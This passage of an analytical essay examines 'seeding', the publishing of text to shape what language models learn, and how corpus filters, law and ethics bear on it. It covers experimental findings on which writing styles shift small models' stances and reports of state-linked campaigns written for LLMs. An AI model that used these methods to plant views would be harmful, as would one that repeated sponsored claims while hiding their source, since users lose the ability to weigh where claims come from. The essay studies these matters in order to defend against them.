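The best-known early case is C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from Common Crawl. Its filter deleted any page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual terms, whatever the context. A 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues found that the list also removed non-pornographic text by and about gay and transgender people, sex educators and sex workers (recounted in Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, 2026). *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites the same audit as evidence that filtering disproportionately removed African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and finds that modern open corpora also underrepresent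 it. The list was meant to remove pornography, but health teachers and pornographers use some of the same words, so a filter that checks only words cannot separate their pages.

Later pipelines rely more on classifiers, which can remove far more than a word list does. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filtering methods on the same sample and measured the share of named-entity mentions each one deleted. The C4 word list removed between 1 and 4.2 percent of mentions, while methods based on similarity to chosen documents removed between 11.2 and 44.6 percent. Yet the quality classifiers left most of the toxic text in place. A curator who uses a quality score to select for another property, such as harmlessness or honesty, may lose a lot of text without gaining much of that property.

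Stranisci and colleagues audited four filters (two word lists and two classifiers) on sentences from 102,727 English documents in a 2024 Common Crawl archive. At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. The researchers asked two linguistics students to decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged.

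That figure is uncertain. Only two people made the judgments, and although they agreed on 85 percent of them, two readers from different backgrounds might have classified the sentences differently. The researchers also chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the automated systems disagreed. Those sentences are harder to classify than average, so the filters may be right more often on the rest of the text they flag.

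The audit also found that the C4 word list flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4 percent of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3 percent of those that mentioned men. These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not measure the share of all text about a group that a corpus would lose. A list of slurs, by contrast, flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about people who are not transgender, because it contained few words about transgender people.

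Political speech is closer to the subject of seeding. The students most often kept a sentence because it gave practical information (76 cases) or expressed a political viewpoint (54). They marked another 17 for removal as politically slanted. One student would have kept a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters, because removing it would lose some political points of view. The audit's three guardrails, separate models that screen text while a chatbot is in use, all flagged that sentence, but none of the four pretraining filters did.

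Existing corpus filters seem to have done little to change the overall political balance. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares corpora that developers curated in different ways and finds their political content very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Each pretraining corpus held between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratios were higher in two post-training datasets, at 6.29 and 4.47, though these contained less political text overall.

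This is only partly reassuring, because those filters were not aimed at advocacy, and the correlation would also be high if every developer's filter removed the same voices. A filter for seeding would act mostly on contested subjects, where a one-sided error would matter more. The same researchers found a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in training data and those in models' output. That does not prove that the data cause the models' stances, but a curator would be unwise to assume that a one-sided error has no effect.

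### Three meanings of "filtering speech"

People who object that a filter removes speech may mean any of three things. A government may be deciding what a model is allowed to learn. A private developer may be choosing what to include, much as an editor does. Or a widely used model may end up unable to represent some view well, whether or not anyone intended that.

The first is censorship in the usual sense. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, gives the example of China, where the Communist Party vets the data used to train AI systems. A developer there who leaves out a banned essay is carrying out the state's decision. An American developer who leaves out the same essay because a classifier gave it a poor score has not censored the author in this sense. The essay stays online, and nobody punishes the writer or prevents anyone from reading it.

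In the United States, the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so an author whose work a developer filters out has no claim under it. The open legal question is whether a government could step in on the author's behalf, for instance by forbidding developers to filter out political advocacy.

The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the nearest precedent. It concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media platforms could remove, rank or label posts. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority also explained that a company is itself speaking when it compiles other people's speech into its own expressive product. The First Amendment protects the company even if it rejects only a few messages, and a state may not override the company's choices "to advance its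 own vision of ideological balance".

### Whether the precedent covers training data

Barthold argues that a developer who chooses a training corpus shapes what the model will express, as an editor shapes a newspaper, because a model tends to reproduce the range of views in its corpus. Barthold also rejects any right to have one's opinions reflected in training data, comparing it to old proposals that would have forced newspapers to print replies. If Barthold is right, a law requiring developers to keep all advocacy would probably be unconstitutional, and so would a law ordering them to remove one side's advocacy.

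*Moody*'s reasoning may not extend to filtering a pretraining corpus. The platforms in that case showed users the posts they had selected, whereas a pretraining corpus is used to build a model and isn't meant for readers. The Court also noted that an organization may be expressing itself in some of its functions but not others. Justice Thomas, who agreed only with the result, called the majority's discussion of social media feeds unnecessary to the decision, which would make it less binding on later courts.

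The purpose of the curation may also matter. The Supreme Court majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to what users do online, without any standards about content. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the decision as protecting mainly the choices that enforce a platform's content guidelines. According to an article in the JOLT Digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, Illinois relied on a similar distinction when it sued TikTok, arguing that the app's recommendations aim only to keep people watching, whatever the subject. The case survived an early First Amendment challenge.

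On this reading, much ordinary curation looks unprotected. A developer who picks text because it raises scores on mathematics tests, for example, is not expressing a view about it. A filter against a named propaganda campaign has a better claim to protection, since the developer has decided not to pass on that campaign's message. Courts may therefore be most willing to protect the filters that provoke the most complaints about speech.

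In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett wrote that the First Amendment protects people's decisions about which messages to exclude, even when an algorithm carries them out. But she was unsure whether any person has made an expressive choice when people ask an AI system to remove "hateful" content and leave it to decide what that means. Under her distinction, a blocklist of domains that staff have investigated is more likely to be protected than an instruction to a language model to delete "manipulative" articles.

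A federal court in Florida considered her doubts in 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot on Character.ai. The judge was not persuaded that the chatbot's words were protected speech and let the case proceed. It later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question. Barthold thinks the judge was wrong, because people have a right to receive information whatever its source and because developers make many choices that shape what a model says. That argument concerns a model's output, so a court could accept it without deciding anything about the training corpus.

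### Neutrality as a condition of sale

A government can also influence models as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must answer factual questions truthfully and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and their developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order also advises the government to be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

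The White House budget office turned this into purchasing rules. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts and update their procedures by March 2026. Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. If they need more, they may ask what the developer did in pretraining that affects factual accuracy, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May to implement the memo.

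Agencies have since taken somewhat different approaches. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, published its own contract clause this autumn. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments after companies objected. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that answers factually. The government may still test the model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, and Wiley Rein expects a formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

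A day later the Pentagon issued a memo that keeps the original principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo states that compliance is mandatory and provides model contract language, which each branch can adapt to the risk of a particular purchase.

These rules do not govern what developers put in a corpus. Barthold, who opposes government control of AI output, thinks the order may be constitutional because it covers only models that the government uses. Still, a developer that trains one model for all its customers may apply a federal buyer's preferences to everyone.

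The rules give a curator reasons both to filter out seeded text and to be wary of filtering. A model that has absorbed a campaign's claims might fail a test for ideological content, but a curator who removed only one side's advocacy on immigration could be accused of building in a partisan judgment. The safest course is a rule about conduct that applies to every side, such as removing articles with false authors. That rule could still leave the corpus lopsided if one side broke it more often, and a test of the model's answers would not reveal why they favored one side.

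European law relies more on disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, so outsiders can learn something about which sources a developer chose. The requirement does not prescribe a balance of viewpoints or give an author a right to inclusion.

### Whether authors or the public have a complaint

There is a strong case against giving authors a right to be included in a training corpus. A developer that leaves out an essay denies its author only a chance to influence the model, and authors have no general claim on other people's attention. A library does not wrong a novelist by declining to buy a book. A right to inclusion would also be unworkable, since every spammer would have it too, and someone would have to decide which exclusions were unfair. If a government decided, it would gain the power over models that critics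 of filtering most fear.

When a filter removes a text, the public may have a better complaint than the text's author. Barthold cites a 2025 poll in which 60 percent of Americans, and 74 percent of those under 30, said they used AI to find information. He takes this as a reason to keep governments away from the models. It is equally a reason to care about the private choices of the few companies that make them, since one company's filter can affect what very many people learn.

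The Supreme Court rejected a version of this complaint in 1974, when it struck down Florida's law on newspaper replies. Florida had defended the law partly by pointing to the influence of a few owners. The majority in *Moody* repeated that even an unfair private market in ideas is better than one in which the government corrects the balance, and added that the government has other tools, such as competition law. So under current American law, the concentration of AI developers does not justify the government telling them which views to include, though it can still give them a moral reason to be careful.

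Filters need more care on subjects with few documents. If a filter deletes 70,000 of 100,000 documents about a famous war, the other 30,000 may well contain every important argument, but if it deletes 70 of 100 documents about a local land dispute, or about any subject in a language with little web text, whole positions may vanish. Errors are also more serious when developers share them. Many corpora start from the same crawl and pass through similar filters, so a view missing from one model may be missing from its competitors too. Chatbot users cannot see which documents a developer removed, and comparing chatbots, as a reader might compare newspapers, may not reveal the gap.

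Developers could answer part of this complaint by publishing their filters' errors. Garland proposes that universities measure a detector's false positives separately for each group of students, using work they already hold. Stranisci and colleagues similarly want developers to release their word lists and report how often each list flags text about different groups. A curator could do the same for advocacy by running a seeding filter over pages from charities, unions, churches and campaign groups of every political leaning and reporting the share it removes from each. In the example with 5,000 advocates' documents, this would have shown that the filter removed 80 percent of them, which the 4 percent average did not reveal. The curator would still have to decide which groups count as honest, and an organization left out would have reason to object.

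## What still separates seeding from honest persuasion

A filter must treat two documents alike if it detects the same features in both. People can still judge one less honest, as they would a forged letter with the same wording as a genuine one. Seeding may likewise differ from honest persuasion in ways the text does not show. The difference might lie in disclosure, truthfulness, the independence of the speakers, the intended reader, or the audience's ability to weigh the source. Any of these could justify a rule against some seeding, even if no filter could enforce it.

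### Manipulation and the publicity test

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and leaves the decision to them, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups.

Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. In an influential version, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. One objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though everyone can see them. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Robert Noggle includes tricks of attention, such as making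 someone dwell on a fact that matters little to their choice. Still others define manipulation as pressure, such as a threat to sulk, but this hardly applies to seeding because someone who publishes a web page has few ways to punish readers for disagreeing.

Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude, arguing that people manipulate when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the target. Mills similarly writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do if it works. This fits a seeder who tests different wordings on a model, because the seeder learns which wording works, not which one the evidence supports.

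Calling something manipulation does not settle whether it is wrong. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because ordinary tact so often involves it. Sophie Gibert thinks it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. A critic of seeding therefore has to explain whom it wrongs and how.

An influence passes the publicity test if it would survive being announced, so the test can be applied without defining manipulation. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow a version from John Rawls that bars a government from adopting any policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) defends a similar requirement for moral rules against Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who think it can be right to do in secret what one could not rightly recommend in public. Seeders who believe that the values of future models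 will decide the fate of billions of animals might find this defense of secrecy attractive.

An influence "survives" disclosure if it would still work once people knew about it, or if its author could still defend it. Whether it would still work is a poor guide to honesty, because an influence can work without appealing to anyone's reason. Coglode's *Transparency Effect* summarizes a 2018 study by Bruns and colleagues, who found that nudges can still work on people who know about them.

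The second meaning depends on how the author describes the influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity, Kant's version applies to the maxim, the principle behind an act, and may allow actual secrecy. "We publish accurate material about our client" is easy to defend in public, but the same page may also fit the description "We publish it so that chatbots will repeat our client's view without our client's name," which is much harder to defend.

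### When the first audience is a training process

These accounts assume that the target is a person, but a seeder's text first reaches a training process. That process does not deliberate, so it has no reasoning to bypass, and treating it as a mechanism does not wrong it. If seeding wrongs anyone, it wrongs the developer or the people who later use the model.

The philosopher Joel Rudinow gives an example that helps separate these two groups. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal. A police officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has deceived the officer and gotten past the psychiatrist by gaming the system.

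A seeder does the same things in reverse order. The seeder first games the system by giving a page the features that the pipeline rewards. A curator may suspect the page but, like the psychiatrist, keep it because the rules give no reason to remove it. A user who never saw the page comes to believe something only later.

Accounts of manipulation disagree about whether seeding manipulates the user. If manipulation is any influence that people can't easily detect, Cowen's columns qualify, since a user usually can't trace a model's opinion to a column. That definition is too broad to be useful here. A narrower one would require the writer to want the source hidden. It would exclude Cowen, who announced his purpose, but include a sponsor who seeds text because the model will drop the sponsor's name. If manipulation is trickery, whether seeding counts depends on the claim, because a user who learns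 something true and well supported has not been tricked.

Under the publicity test, the chatbot would tell the user that a named sponsor had published text to obtain the answer it gave. If the user checked the reasons for the answer and still found it convincing, the influence would look much like honest persuasion. In practice, nobody can make this disclosure, because developers can rarely trace an answer to particular documents.

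### Disclosure

Requiring sponsors to name themselves would rule out the Pravda network and any discussion thread that an agency had "strengthened" without mentioning its client. It would permit Clock Tower X's sites and the Hanover Institute, which name the Israeli government in their footers.

Some critics think disclosure is not enough. Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that he had never heard of a lobbying interest manipulating search results in this way. Schmidt (2017) offers one possible reason to require more than disclosure. He argues in *The Power to Nudge* that governments can nudge citizens without dominating them if the nudging is both transparent and under democratic control. American voters have no control over what another government publishes for them, even when it clearly identifies itself as the source.

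Curators can find a disclosure notice, but they can't tell a page with no sponsor from a page that hides one. A seeder can comply with a disclosure rule by adding one line of small type. The notice may make human readers trust the page somewhat less, but it probably has less effect on a model, for which it is a few words among thousands.

### Truthfulness

Truthfulness rules out false claims and false bylines. Curators can check for some of these, as OpenAI did when it compared the names on the Burke Institute's articles with those of the real authors. Language models also make it easier to check simple facts in bulk. On contested subjects, however, a curator has to take a side before removing false claims.

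A seeder can be truthful in a narrow sense while choosing which true things to publish. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* quotes American records that describe the Hanover Institute's articles as "factual, source-supported informational materials". Much of what the institute publishes may fit that description. But Responsible Statecraft found that the institute describes the research it cites as "peer-reviewed and academic", although it often cites the Israeli army and foreign ministry.

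Noggle's point about attention gives a stricter standard, under which true statements can mislead by directing readers to the wrong facts. That would cover the slant in the Pentagon-linked news sites, but also a great many newspaper columns. To apply it, a curator would have to decide which facts matter most, which is usually what the two sides are arguing about.

### Independence of the voices

Clock Tower X's 11 sites all name their sponsor, but together they can still mislead readers. The Washington Examiner found that each site claims a separate identity. Allyvia presents itself as an organization, Cognitura as a research and education platform, and both Fact Signal and Feeding You Fiction as fact-checkers. A reader who finds a claim on both fact-checking sites may think that two groups confirmed it, when the same contractor published it on both.

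Curators are more likely to detect this difference than the others, because they can find evidence of it by comparing documents. Sites run by one firm may share footers, tracking codes or publication times. A curator who finds these links can count the sites as one source without judging whether their claims are true.

A seeder can avoid this by persuading outlets that really are separate. Under its contract, Clock Tower X is also expected to place its messages in the properties of Salem Media Network, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is an executive. If a presenter there repeats a message out of conviction, it is unclear whether that presenter counts as an independent voice, because the message still arrived through a paid contract. A crawl shows only that several outlets made the same point.

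### The intended reader

Writing for machines is a weak test of seeding on its own, because people also do it for harmless reasons. To many people, though, it seems the plainest difference between seeding and persuasion. Drop Site News reports, in the opening of its investigation that the Quincy Institute reprints, that the key audience for Parscale's sites is "not even humans". The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes a more harmless case, that of Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's legislature whose interest in helping small businesses did not appear in chatbots' answers. After he published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, the chatbots began to connect his history with his policies. Lloyd wrote partly for machines, but he did so under his own name and about his own campaign.

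The Ballot Brief, an election reference site, is a harder case. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, describes it as an AI-built site controlled by one man. He quotes tests by The Washington Post in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. These citations came from web search, not training, but they show how far a site can reach through chatbots, whether or not many people visit it.

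The intended reader matters mostly because human readers can object. If nobody reads a page, nobody corrects it, and its claim may enter the corpus without a reply. A curator cannot tell whom the writer had in mind but can look for replies elsewhere in the crawl. Seeders can easily name a human audience in filings and contracts. Piro's filing lists the American public, and Clock Tower X's contract measures success by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches.

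### Writing that moves models

The intended reader would matter more if text for training models had to differ from candid writing for people. One small study suggests that it might have to. In *Assert, don't describe*, a paper from CaML, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, each pair describing the same situation but differing in one of ten features of style. For each feature, they trained one copy of a model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They repeated this five times with each of two models, one with about 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

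They then gave each copy 50 questions, each with two ready-made answers. One favoured animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The two answers used nearly the same vocabulary, so a copy could not score well just by recognizing words about animals. A copy's score was the average log-probability per token that it gave the first answer, minus the same figure for the second. The table shows the score after training on passages with the feature, minus the score after training on passages without it.

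| Feature of the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain instead of tentative claims | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe instead of mild harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present instead of distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
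| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

The tenth feature, writing in the first person, made no significant difference. A gap of 0.192 means that, compared with tentative wording, wording that expressed certainty made the answer favouring animals about 21 percent more likely per token relative to the other answer.

Brazilek and Dunn advise advocates to assert a position instead of neutrally describing a scene. An honest writer can often do this, since someone who thinks a practice is cruel can say so. The results on hedging are more troubling, because the hedges in the passages concerned facts. In one pair of passages, an animal "appears to be" trapped in a ventilation shaft in one version and is trapped there in the other. A writer who removed such hedges to influence a model would sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. Concrete detail may also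 separate seeding from persuasion, since Brazilek and Dunn cite research in which absorption in a concrete story changed people's minds more than direct argument did.

The evidence is thin, however. Both models are tiny by current standards, and most of the gains from assertive styles shrank on the larger one. Certainty and hedging are almost the same contrast in reverse, yet on Mistral one had a clear effect and the other almost none, so the exact wording may matter a lot. Before training, both models preferred the answer favouring animals on 48 of the 50 questions. On Llama, most of the training lowered that preference, and only moral vocabulary, evaluative adjectives and severe harm raised it. The study also trained finished base models on a little extra text, which may work differently from adding the same text to a pretraining corpus.

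Even if the effect is real, it would not give curators a good filter. Sermons, editorials and campaign leaflets are also confident and full of moral words, and seeders who want search tools to cite them have a reason to avoid that style. Piro's website, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, offers content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", and the Hanover Institute's reports are neutral in tone.

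### Whether the audience can weigh the source

Someone who reads a tobacco company's column about smoking can discount it because they know who wrote it. A model's users can't do this when source laundering hides where a claim came from. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Waight and colleagues, who describe a process that "severs information and opinion from their source".

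Chatbots that search the web could avoid the problem by passing on a page's disclosure. In July 2026, Drop Site News tested whether they do by asking five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint.org, one of Parscale's sites, whose footer names the sponsor. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli influence operation, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

That test was easy because the question named the site. Users more often ask about a subject. When Drop Site asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. A user who saw the name Allyvia would not know who paid for the site.

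A larger audit suggests that such omissions are common. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that NewsGuard collected 168 answers about American elections from seven chatbots. About 81 of the answers (48.2 percent) cited at least one partisan site that looks like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sites, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the gap between 81 and one is very large.

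GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. GDI chose subjects with little mainstream coverage, so the figure does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. GDI accepts that a chatbot may cite such a site if it makes the source clear and puts the claim in context.

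This difference, unlike the others, depends on the model as well as the document. Curators can't detect it by reading a page, but developers can measure it by asking the model questions, as Drop Site did. It also doesn't separate seeders from advocates, because training can strip the name from an honest charity's report as easily as from a covert campaign's. Unlike someone who seeds in order to lose the name, a seeder who wanted users to be able to weigh the source would have reason to write the sponsor's name into each claim ("the ministry argues that ..."), because a model is then more likely to learn the two together.

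### Rules about conduct

Existing rules mostly avoid judging what a text claims. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, which Congress passed in 1938 out of concern about Nazi propaganda, requires both campaigns for Israel to label what they publish and file copies within 48 hours. The act bans no message and imposes the same duties for true and false material. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court let the government classify three Canadian films about acid rain and nuclear war as "political propaganda", partly because the act did not stop anyone from showing them. Congress later removed that term from the act.

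Copies filed with the Justice Department under the Foreign Agents Registration Act could be useful to curators. The Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) shows an update date of August 6, and the department's stamp shows that the copy arrived at 6:13 p.m. the next day. The copy captures the whole web page, including the menu, so a curator could match its text with pages in a crawl. But the act covers only foreign clients. In February 2025 the attorney general also told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under it for conduct resembling traditional espionage, so a sponsor who never registers now faces less risk of prosecution.

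Social media platforms have a different rule, against "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Meta uses the term for networks that rely on fake accounts to mislead people about who is behind them, and it removes these networks regardless of what they post. In 2024, Meta and OpenAI said they had taken down fake accounts tied to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm that had used OpenAI's tools to write articles and comments, according to Michigan Public (2024). Someone who posted the same comments under their own name would not have broken this rule. OpenAI took similar action in October 2026 against operations from Russia and Iran that used fake journalists and a front research center, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Фальшивые журналисты и подставной исследовательский центр* (2026).

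Critics object that such rules are vague and that platforms enforce them unevenly. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in 2020 that Facebook had never made clear how coordinated inauthentic behavior differs from the ordinary coordination of fans and campaign volunteers. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, wrote that the company took nine months to act against a network that promoted the president of Honduras. Outsiders can seldom check these decisions, because the evidence consists of logins and account records that only the platform holds.

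The Public Relations Society of America's code requires members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent, and it treats campaigns for undisclosed interest groups as misconduct. But the society stopped emphasizing enforcement in 2000, and people can practice public relations without joining.

All these rules depend on evidence from outside the text, such as contracts, account records or complaints. Curators can use what others find, but a published list of offenders covers only campaigns someone has already caught.

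### The line through public relations

Ordinary public relations often fails the same tests. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers on X probably received money to endorse and link to articles, many of them friendly to the AI industry. Most of the posts did not mention payment. The posts fail the tests of disclosure and independence, but the influencers were real people with human readers, and nothing suggests that the campaign was aimed at AI models.

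An election ad can fail the publicity test without hiding its sponsor. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) compares two ads from political groups that received AI industry money. One told Utah voters that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. The other praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Both descriptions may be accurate, but each ad would probably persuade fewer people if its viewers also saw the other and knew where the money came from.

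If so much public relations fails these tests, a defender of seeding can argue that critics are holding seeders to a standard that nobody else meets. This is a good objection to anyone who treats all public relations as honest, but it does not show that the tests are wrong. The tests separate public relations firms and seeders who say who they are from those who hide it. Lloyd's signed answers and an openly sponsored charity report both belong in the first group. The convergence argument is right that a seeder may do what a public relations firm does, but this does not justify seeding if the firm's methods are deceptive.

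Text that trains models may also deserve stricter standards than social media posts, because a model's users don't see the original text or who posted it, and one model may repeat the claim to millions of them. People on X can see who is posting, and many know that influencers take money. A developer who sets stricter standards has to apply them to popular causes and domestic companies as well as foreign governments. A rule that removed the Hanover Institute's material but kept articles promoted through hidden payments would penalize the more transparent of the two, since the institute names its sponsor.

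## Raising the cost of seeding to the cost of honest persuasion

Rules against deception work only when someone can expose the seeder. For other seeders, the convergence argument supports making seeding cost as much as honest persuasion.

### The aim as a formula

Suppose a seeder pays *c* to produce and publish a document, and a share *s* of such documents survives filtering. Each surviving document then costs *c*/*s* on average, because the seeder also pays for the ones the filter removes. Let *h* be what an honest advocate pays for a document with the same standing in the corpus. The curator wants

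*c*/*s* ≥ *h*.

Suppose a machine-written article costs $1, an honest one costs $1,000, and nearly all honest articles survive. The table shows what a seeder with $100,000 gets.

| Method | Cost per article | Survival rate | Cost per surviving article | Surviving articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap articles, weak filter | $1 | 50% | $2 | 50,000 |
| Cheap articles, strict filter | $1 | 1% | $100 | 1,000 |
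| Cheap articles, very strict filter | $1 | 0.1% | $1,000 | 100 |
| Articles made the honest way | $1,000 | Nearly 100% | $1,000 | About 100 |

If a filter removes 99 percent of the cheap articles, each one that gets through costs the seeder $100, a tenth of the price of an honest article. At 99.9 percent, it costs $1,000, and the seeder may as well pay that for an article that a good advocate could have written. Tightening the filter against cheap text can't raise the price further, because the seeder no longer uses cheap text. Any filter that removes the $1,000 articles will also remove honest ones with the same features.

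Filters also remove some honest documents, which raises *h*. If honest articles cost $1,000 each and half survive, each surviving one costs $2,000. A filter that removes the same share of honest and seeded articles raises both costs by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If a seeded article costs $1 and an honest one costs $1,000, honest articles must survive 1,000 times as often for the costs to match. In the test by Graf and colleagues, pages with natural comments survived only about 1.3 times as often as pages with planted ones, which is far too little to close that gap, though a filter built for the purpose might do better.

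Developers could measure *s* by commissioning a batch of seeded articles and running them through their own pipeline without publishing them. The prices *c* and *h* are harder to find out.

### What seeded documents cost

Generating text costs very little. If a model costs $15 per million tokens, a 1,500-word article of about 2,000 tokens can be generated for 3 cents. Scott Alexander's $5,000 grant for Silverbook's 5,000 novels comes to $1 of computing per novel, although the project may have had other costs.

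The Hanover Institute's reports allow a very rough estimate of what a professional campaign costs. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* counted 124 reports from 6 to 14 August 2026. Piro's $900,000 work order could therefore have paid at most about $7,300 per report, and the real figure is probably much lower. The order, which the U.S. Department of Justice publishes, doesn't mention reports. Besides the video budget, it sets aside $190,000 for strategy and scripts and $100,000 for measurement, all for content on digital and social media platforms. The institute also kept publishing after 14 August, so the money has to cover more than 124 reports.

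The later $100,000 order fits the reports better. According to The Jerusalem Post, it is called the "Fact-Based Content Initiative" and covers research and editorial work in two monthly installments of $50,000. It averages about $806 per report over the same 124 reports, and the two orders together average about $8,065 per report. 404 Media describes the orders as invoices and says that Havas paid the second one, but the Post notes that the filings alone do not prove that anyone paid the full amounts.

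Even an accurate average cost would be a poor guide to whether a filter deters the campaign. Most of the money may have gone to planning and setting up the site, after which another machine-written report might cost a few dollars. A seeder deciding whether to publish 100 more reports will consider that smaller cost, so it is the better value for *c*.

The price of earned media is calculated the same way as the price of seeding, because an agency usually charges whether or not a newspaper runs the story. If an agency charges $6,000 to offer a study to 30 newspapers and two of them cover it, each story costs $3,000. An advocate with a dull study pays more per story than one with an interesting study, which is one reason to prefer this kind of cost to a flat fee.

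### What equal cost achieves

The clearest gain is that seeders would produce less text. On a subject with 100,000 other documents, the seeder with $100,000 would supply a third of all the text at $2 per article, but only 0.1 percent at $1,000 per article.

If seeding costs as much as honest persuasion, seeders may also face rebuttal, provided they spend the extra money on winning readers. A journalist who covers a sponsored study will often call a critic, whose reply may then enter the corpus too. Spending the money on better prose or a more polished website doesn't prompt critics to reply.

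More expensive campaigns also tend to involve more people and more payments, which investigators can trace. The Post found that a digital strategist registered with the Justice Department as a subcontractor, paid a flat fee of $50,000, two days after the date of Piro's second order. The Quincy Institute says that Israel's use of firms that must register has created "a new paper trail". It also says that some of these firms have flouted the transparency rules and that paid influencers have not disclosed their links to the government. The law makes this trail public only for foreign clients, so a domestic company's payments would usually stay hidden.

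Even if seeding a document costs as much as honest persuasion, the document can still be false, its sponsor hidden and the corpus unbalanced. Sponsors give up when seeding costs more than they think it is worth, and honest persuasion may cost much less than that. If the cost is $1,000, for example, a sponsor who values a place in the corpus at more than $1,000 still has reason to pay.

### Why an equal price cannot sort honest from dishonest

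*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when a high cost can reveal who is sincere. An employer can't see how productive applicants are but can see their education. Education helps to tell applicants apart only if it takes the less productive ones more money, time or effort.

In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will skip education if 2 − *y*\* < 1, which means *y*\* > 1. The more productive workers will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If education cost both groups 1 per unit, both would get it only if *y*\* < 1, so no requirement could separate them.

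In the job-market analogy, dishonest seeders correspond to the less productive workers, honest advocates to the more productive ones, and a place in the corpus to the wage. If a place costs both groups $1,000 and they value it equally, either both will pay or neither will. A curator who equalizes the cost therefore limits the volume of seeding but learns nothing about who is honest.

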